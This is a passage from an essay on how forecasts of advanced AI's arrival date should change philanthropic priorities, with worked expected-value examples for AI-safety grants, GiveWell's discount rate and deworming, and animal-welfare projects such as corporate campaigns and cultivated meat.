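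The illustration below compares two projects, each useful in only one scenario. The remaining 40% of the probability covers arrival dates for which neither would help.

| | Early arrival (2027) | Medium arrival (2035) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 40% |
| Reduction in takeover risk, in percentage points | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Value of planning for this date (the product) | 0.040 | 0.028 |

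Planning for 2027 is better here, even though 2035 is twice as likely and would lead to a better future. But if the project for 2027 had to spend half its time hiring, it would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points. Its value would fall to 0.020, and planning for 2035 would be better. 2027 would still have higher leverage (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, compared with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07), but not by enough to make up for being half as likely.

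For work to improve futures without an AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for dates like 2045, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later. But if the chance of avoiding one is 60% in the early scenario and 90% in the late one, the same improvement is worth only one and a half times as much in the late scenario. Planning for the early scenario is better if a donor can improve the future by more than that ratio there. This could easily be the case, because people in AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies and would probably have less influence over a Chinese or government project. Forethought is unsure in which scenario a donor could improve the future most, so its recommendation here is weaker than its advice on preventing takeover.

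### The important decisions may come later than the AI

Treating AI's arrival as a deadline can also mislead donors, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it arrives and others afterwards. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by March 2031, but he told Levin that roughly 40% of the importance of these decisions lies after 2036. He put 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036.

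Levin uses these figures to consider whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes the degree makes her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. If she skips the degree, she can work on all the important decisions, for a total of 100. If she takes it, she misses the first 15% but does 1.4 times as much good on the next 45% and the usual amount on the last 40%. Her total is then 1.4 × 45 + 40 = 103, so taking the degree is slightly better.

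He then adds leverage, counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in the middle years and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The first two years now make up 44% of the total instead of 15%, and doing the degree achieves only about 74% as much as starting work immediately. The two choices would be equally good if work before 2029 were only 1.2 times as valuable as work in the middle years.

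A donor considering a scholarship programme faces the same calculation. Levin warns that his multipliers may be completely wrong, because he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff. But with a threshold of 1.2, a donor can prefer people who can start work now without believing in a threefold difference.

### Matching projects to dates

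Many grants are useful only if AI arrives late enough for them to pay off. The table combines examples from Forethought and Delaney.

| Project | When it is most useful | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques | Early arrival | Developers will probably still be using similar methods |
| Policy work inside AI companies | Very early arrival | Staff can change a company's rules quickly |
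| Work on American government policy | Any date | The government matters in every scenario |
| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 or later | Students need years to qualify and gain experience |
| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | 2035 or later | They can use a first office to reach a more powerful one |
| An AI safety field in China | 2035 or later | It takes years to build, and China is likelier to lead |

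A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 and then needs two years of training can begin research in 2033. She contributes nothing in the 2027 scenario, about three years of work in the 2035 scenario and thirteen in the 2045 scenario. If the scenarios have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, her expected total is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 13 = 6.4 years. Most of that comes from the 2045 scenario, where the field will probably become more crowded and an extra researcher less valuable.

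Junior candidates have a similar problem. Someone who wins a seat in a state legislature in 2028 might be in Congress by 2035, but she may also lose, leave politics or stop caring about AI. A donor who expects advanced AI soon would do better to back someone running for a powerful office now, though that would probably cost more because other donors want influence over that office too.

Building a Chinese AI safety field is useful only if it is ready in time and China has an important role. Suppose the field would be 60% ready by 2035 and fully ready by 2045. Suppose also that China's chances of leading match Taylor's estimates of its chances of gaining a decisive advantage, which are 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. A donor would then multiply the field's value by 0.6 × 30% = 18% if advanced AI arrives in 2035, and by 50% if it arrives in 2045. But Forethought thinks Chinese leadership would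 make the future worse, so preventing a takeover there would do less good. A donor who doubts that Chinese leadership would be worse has a stronger reason to fund the project, provided she still thinks China might lead.

Plans that use existing techniques go out of date more quickly. Ord notes in *Broad timelines* (2026) that large language models did not exist nine years earlier, and that today's leading companies may no longer lead within another nine. A specific plan for securing one company's models might be excellent in 2027 but useless in 2035.

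### Hedging across dates

A large funder can support several of these projects at once. Suppose each doubling of spending on a scenario removes the same share of its risk, and an early arrival accounts for 71% of the total risk, as in the earlier example. The best split is then 71% of the money for the early scenario and 29% for later ones. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggests separate projects for different dates rather than a single strategy for all of them.

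A small donor doesn't have to divide her own giving this way, because she can look at what others already fund. If 90% of the field's money were going to the early scenario, an extra dollar would do more than three times as much good in the later scenarios as in the early one. She should then give everything to the later ones, which would make the field's overall spending more balanced.

It is hard to tell which scenario other funders are neglecting. Ord thinks people working on AI safety already lean strongly towards early dates and may be betting on them, but that governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for early AI. One reader replied that much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be time to act on it. Levin suspects that the field's current division isn't far from what his leverage figures imply, but neither he nor the others counted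 how the field spends its money.

How donors divide their money between early and late scenarios also depends on which work can wait. They can write detailed plans for 2045 much later, when they know more about the AI, but they may not be able to build a research field in China in two years. They should therefore give more to early scenarios now than the probabilities and risks alone suggest, but still fund projects for later scenarios that need many years of work.

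Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after considering AI timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

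Donors can also choose work that is useful on many dates. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, a project that does 100 units of good only in that case has an expected value of 20, while a project that does 30 units of good whenever AI arrives is worth 30. Greenblatt is more favourable to early projects, as his forecasts would suggest. The early project is worth more than the other if it also does 15 units of good when AI comes later, since its expected value is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 32. Forethought's example of such a project is a group of researchers who come together to prepare for early AI and move on to other problems if it doesn't arrive.

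### If the early date passes

Preparing for early AI can be the right decision and still look foolish afterward. Cotton-Barratt imagined a danger with a 1% chance of arriving soon. If it didn't arrive, people would usually look back and think the chance had been practically zero. He worried that this would discourage people from spending years on the problem, and that a large, confident campaign about early AI could make it harder to get attention for a later danger.

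Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many people took the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. A campaign that names a date can lose more influence than it gains on average, even if the warning has a fair chance of being right. Suppose a campaign that names 2027 gains 10 units of influence if AI arrives that year, which has a 20% chance, and loses 3 units of later influence if it doesn't. The expected gain is 2 units and the expected loss is 2.4. A campaign that gives a range of dates might persuade fewer people at first, but it would also lose less influence if AI didn't arrive in 2027.

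Other drawbacks depend on what a donor gives up to move quickly. She might fund a weak founder because there seems to be no time to find a better one, or support a politician whose other policies she dislikes because he is in office now. Ord thinks people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to influence today's leaders. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the donor will have lived with the compromise for fourteen years, whereas a team she hired in 2026 to write emergency plans could have revised them many times.

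## What do AI timelines mean for giving to global health and animal welfare?

For a donor who prioritizes malaria or factory farming, AI timelines still affect which projects to fund within that cause. A malaria net protects people for about two years, so AI has little time to affect its benefits. AI has more time to affect the benefits of deworming, which gives children cheap pills against intestinal worms. The case for deworming rests mainly on evidence that treated children earn more as adults, and a child who takes the pills in 2026 may not start work until 2040.

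### Three ways AI could overtake a grant

Applying a single "AI discount" to the future benefits of grants is misleading, because each possible outcome of AI reduces the value of different benefits. AI might cure a disease before a grant to fight it takes effect, so that the people the grant would have helped recover anyway. It might make recipients rich, so that extra income matters less to them, or it might kill them along with everyone else.

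| Benefit | AI cures the disease | AI makes recipients rich | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher adult earnings for a child who has had treatment | No change | Worth much less | Lost from then on |
| The life of a child the grant has saved | No change, or a longer life | No change, or a better life | Cut short |
| A new vaccine that will be ready in 15 years | Mostly redundant | Still useful, but recipients could pay for it | Lost |

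If AI makes families richer, the extra earnings from deworming will be worth less to them, but how much less depends on how deworming raises earnings. In a rough internal note on its discount rate, GiveWell (2020) assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.59. If a family becomes ten times richer, an extra $50 a year is then worth about 1/39 as much to them. But if deworming raises earnings by a fixed percentage, the extra income also grows tenfold, and the benefit is worth about a quarter as much as before. If AI takes over the work and the family lives on transfers, better health may not raise its income at all.

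### How much late benefits lose

Suppose, to begin with, that AI's arrival wipes out every benefit still to come. With a yearly hazard h, a benefit that arrives evenly between year a and year b keeps this share of its value:

(e^(−ha) − e^(−hb)) ÷ (h × (b − a))

For years 10 to 50 and a hazard of 5%, that is (0.61 − 0.08) ÷ 2, or about 26%.

| Yearly hazard | Benefit in years 0 to 2 | Benefit in years 10 to 50 | Years 10 to 50, after a 4% discount for other reasons |
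|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 56% | 62% |
| 5% | 95% | 26% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% | 13% |

The last column is closer to GiveWell's situation. GiveWell already discounts future income by 4% a year, so the most distant years have little weight even without accounting for AI.

OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, applied this reasoning to GiveWell's estimates for deworming. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% made deworming 19% less cost-effective, and raising it to 7%, a rate he chose to reflect Cotra's forecast of 2040, made it 45% to 46% less cost-effective. The loss is probably somewhat smaller now, because GiveWell has since adjusted its estimate for benefits that fade over time, which leaves less of their value in the years that AI might disrupt. Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains this adjustment, which followed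 criticism from the Happier Lives Institute.

A reader, MichaelStJules, objected that AI could take years to have much effect on the poorest countries, even after transforming rich ones. With a 5% hazard, a ten-year delay would raise the 26% in the table to 43%. Another reader expected the delay to be too short to matter. Nobody has good evidence on this, though electricity and clean water still haven't reached everyone. If AI caused extinction, there would be no such delay.

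### Is a child's life worth more if AI is coming?

Bed nets are valuable mainly because they save lives, so AI would reduce their value mainly by causing extinction. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and a one in ten chance of killing everyone when it does. A child who would otherwise live another 60 years would then lose about five of those years on average, or 8%. With the same yearly chance of AI arriving, deworming's earnings benefits could lose most of their value even if everyone survives.

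AI could also lengthen the child's life. If there is a 30% chance that new medicine gives her another 40 years, she gains 12 years on average, more than the five she loses to the risk of extinction. MichaelStJules made this point too, and OscarD agreed that the life expectancy of someone alive today might exceed 100 years.

I would not give these extra years much weight in choosing a charity. They depend on medicine that doesn't exist yet and would have to reach poor families, while the usual case for bed nets depends on trials. They also apply to anyone a donor saves, so they don't help the donor choose between nets and vitamin A supplements. They do strengthen the case for saving lives over raising incomes, and they make saving a 50-year-old look better relative to saving a child, since both might live to receive the same treatments.

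GiveWell values malaria nets partly because children who avoid malaria may earn more later. But health makes up most of the value of what GiveWell funds, at 77% across the portfolio according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Even if AI made every income gain worthless, the portfolio would lose less than a quarter of its estimated value.

### What GiveWell assumes

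GiveWell's 4% discount rate has three parts. It takes off 1.7% a year because people will be richer later and need extra income less, and 0.9% because benefits such as better nutrition probably build on one another in ways its models omit. The remaining 1.4% is for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some upheaval stops the expected benefits from appearing. The note lists changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability as examples, but doesn't mention AI. GiveWell applies the rate to income gains, including those that follow from better health in childhood, but not to deaths averted.

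A 1.4% yearly chance of upheaval implies a median wait of about 50 years. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, or roughly 2% a year. Metaculus's median of 2032 implies about 11% a year. GiveWell could defend 1.4% by arguing that AI will reach poor countries slowly, but it doesn't do so in the note. OscarD asked only that GiveWell either raise the rate or explain why its view differed. GiveWell replied under his post, thanking him for his entry, but did not discuss his argument.

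Other reviewers have proposed smaller changes. Sanjay Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, tentatively recommended a rate of 4.8%, mainly to allow more for catastrophes. This would lower deworming's estimated cost-effectiveness by about 15%. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* would raise the allowance for growing incomes from 1.7% to 2.0%. It also notes that much of the economic literature supports a lower rate for health than for money. In January 2026, *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* recommended moving from 4% to 4.3%, which suggests that GiveWell was still using 4%.

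In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell describes an AI model that catches errors in its spreadsheets under human supervision, and less successful attempts to have AI criticise its research. GiveWell discusses AI there as a tool for researchers and does not address how AI might affect the people its grants are meant to help.

The missing adjustment for AI timelines probably matters little for nets, vaccines and vitamin A. It could change the ranking for deworming and for the long-run effects of cash transfers, so GiveWell should publish the timeline it is assuming.

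### A billion dollars for GiveWell

On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes AI progress as "a secondary factor" in the decision. The main reason is that Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in the coming years.

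As Kaufman argued about his own donations, money does more good before new donors arrive. Giving now also lets charities grow in time to use the new donors' larger sums. Coefficient Giving warns that the new money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. It doesn't name the assets, but it probably means shares in AI companies.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures expect that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that it needs less global health aid. Money held back for the 2040s might then do little good, so a shorter timeline is a second reason to spend a fixed budget sooner. Alexander Berger and his colleague Otis Reid, who made the decision with Good Ventures, have different timelines, which the announcement doesn't give. A third reason is that Good Ventures has long wanted to give faster.

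The size of the gift therefore reveals little about when Coefficient Giving expects AGI. A donor who expected AGI in 2060 could have made the same gift if they also expected Anthropic's shareholders to start giving in 2027. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) again called the increase a one-off surge and attributed it to expected funding, without mentioning timelines.

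Both organisations also lowered the standard a grant has to meet. Coefficient Giving will now pay up to about $100 to give someone a year of healthy life, up from about $50. GiveWell had already lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark for good done per dollar. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change may add around $90 million of grants this year. GiveWell attributes its growth to the lower threshold, larger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a research team that has doubled to 79 people. It also expects substantial new donations, but it doesn't mention AI in explaining its growth. It expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026 from all its donors, so some of Coefficient Giving's money will probably reach charities later.

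Coefficient Giving thinks its new threshold is equivalent to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, which would make it less demanding than GiveWell's threshold of 6. The conversion is rough. In 2025, researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. That difference is much larger than any plausible AI adjustment to a portfolio made up mostly of health benefits.

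### Preparing global health for AI

Coefficient Giving has also started to fund work on global health in an era of transformative AI, a possibility that GiveWell's discount rate leaves out. Its *Request for Proposals* on the subject offered $10 million to $30 million, or 1% to 3% of the GiveWell gift, and took applications until 21 August 2026. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth doesn't focus on transformative AI.

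Among other projects, the call invites studies of how cost-effectiveness estimates should change. Researchers might give health more weight relative to income, for example, or lower the priority of problems that AI is likely to solve soon. The call excludes ordinary uses of AI as a tool in clinics or schools. It also excludes catastrophic risks, which another of the funder's programmes covers.

In some scenarios, AI greatly speeds up drug design but barely speeds up clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing, so it cures diseases more slowly than its speed in the laboratory implies. If a vaccine needs five years of design and seven years of everything else, instant design still leaves a seven-year wait. A donor who expects this has less reason to fund another vaccine laboratory and more reason to fund trial sites and regulators in poor countries, which take years to build and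 would be useful for whatever AI invents.

In another of the scenarios, AI makes poor countries poorer. Call centres and outsourced programming could disappear, and factories could move back to rich countries, leaving a large young population without the jobs that helped other countries to develop. Extra income would then be worth more to poor families than GiveWell assumes, but less if AI made them rich. Coefficient Giving suggests funding research on how such countries could collect taxes when wages shrink, and on cash transfers that could cope with sudden unemployment.

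### Animals

Corporate campaigns press companies to treat animals better, for instance by buying only cage-free eggs. Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, could replace animal farming altogether but may take decades to become cheap. Suppose a campaign's benefits arrive in years 2 to 12 and those of cultivated meat in years 15 to 45, and that the arrival of advanced AI makes both irrelevant.

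| Yearly hazard | Campaign keeps | Cultivated meat keeps | How much more good cultivated meat must promise to match the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 56% | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 71% | 24% | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 52% | 7% | 7 times |

Cultivated meat could well offer seven times as much, since it might end factory farming rather than improve it. The assumption that AI will make the work irrelevant is also much less safe for animals than for people. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare programme, whether he was only improving conditions until AI solved the problem, Bollard replied that the end of factory farming was "far from inevitable". The number of animals in factory farms grows by about 2% a year. If AI has only an even chance of making either project irrelevant, the multiple at a 10% hazard falls from 7 to 1.4.

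Bollard set out the disagreement in Open Philanthropy's November 2023 newsletter, *What could AI mean for animals?* Optimists expect AGI to bring so much wealth, technology and moral progress that factory farming becomes obsolete. Pessimists think it may make people's current bias against farm animals permanent, and perhaps create a vast population of digital beings that people could abuse. Bollard did not know who was right, but was pessimistic about the near term and somewhat more optimistic about the longer run.

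He has since described how the bad outcome might happen. An AI could learn from human behaviour that people accept mass cruelty as long as it stays out of sight, and then slow moral progress by repeating that lesson. AI could also help producers breed and manage animals for even higher output while keeping them just healthy enough to survive.

If the present treatment of animals could become permanent, a donor has a reason to change it before AGI arrives, and the usual discount is misleading. A reform that lasts ten years but has a 1% chance of lasting a thousand is worth about twice as much as one certain to end after ten. This favours funding work on laws, public attitudes and how AI companies train their models to regard animals. But the 1% is invented, and campaigners can easily claim that the reform they prefer is the one that will last.

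A reader of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* suggested that animal advocates should focus on futures with transformative AI, because the outlook for animals without it is so poor that only those futures offer a large reduction in suffering. But after about two days of research for *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben West (2025) concluded that AI did not yet justify radical changes to the field, and that some ideas were worth studying but not ready for large grants. A donor could fund those studies and keep supporting campaigns that produce results within a few years, which remain good options under most timelines.

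### The case for leaving these budgets alone

Some donors resist moving money to AI because they aren't sure which moral view is right. If a donor gives even modest weight to the view that future people matter as much as present ones, the huge number of future people can dominate her calculation and leave nothing for malaria. Under worldview diversification, she avoids this by giving each plausible set of values and assumptions its own share of the budget. Berger thinks funding GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants alongside riskier ones brings a modest extra benefit from diversification, but Reid thinks comparing cost-effectiveness already captures it.

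Diversification is a good reason to keep some money in global health when AI forecasts change, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI when deciding how to spend that money. A donor who reserves half her money for people alive today still has to choose between bed nets and deworming, and AI timelines can affect that choice.

Global health donors can also find out whether their grants worked. A large randomised trial found that mass distribution of the antibiotic azithromycin reduced child deaths by roughly 14%. GiveWell is paying for dried-blood tests in Burkina Faso to learn whether parents give their children the later doses of malaria medicine at home. AI safety donors have no comparable way to test whether their grants reduce the risk of AI takeover. But the feedback global health donors get is mostly about early results. Nobody can check now what a child who took deworming pills this year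 will earn in 2050, so the argument from feedback also favours programmes with quick, measurable benefits.

Donors have another reason to be cautious about forecasts, since experts have underestimated AI's progress on tests and AI 2027 overestimated how fast AI would advance. For some choices, though, a rough forecast is enough. Suppose that, at GiveWell's present discount rate, a deworming grant is expected to do 50% more good than a grant for nets, and that all of deworming's benefit comes from higher earnings in years 10 to 50. An added chance of just under 2% a year that AI ends this benefit would make the two grants equal. A donor could therefore prefer nets without expecting AGI by 2032, but she would have to believe that AGI would affect the recipients soon after it arrived.

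People who accept short timelines can object from the other direction. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist with no expertise in AI safety, reasoned that by 2040 he would either be dead or live in a world that hardly needed his help, so he should give generously to global health now. He quoted an earlier comment by Jackson Wagner that a funder who expects AGI soon and spends all its money on quick welfare gains "almost seems like parody", because it could be trying to influence the transition instead. Wagner explained that he had meant very large funders, and that giving to effective health charities is admirable. He suggested work that serves both aims, such as speeding up clinical trials and getting new treatments to poor countries quickly.

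Caleb Maresca, the economist who modelled AI's effect on interest rates, replied that AI could instead put billions of people out of work while making capital more valuable, so a donor who saved could help many more of them later. He added that animals might still need help even if AI went well for people. Tristan Cook thought money would probably be useless by then and favoured giving faster. A donor who finds Maresca's scenario plausible could save part of her money for it, but those savings will come too late for the young children who die in the meantime. More than four million die each year in poorer countries, most of them from preventable causes.
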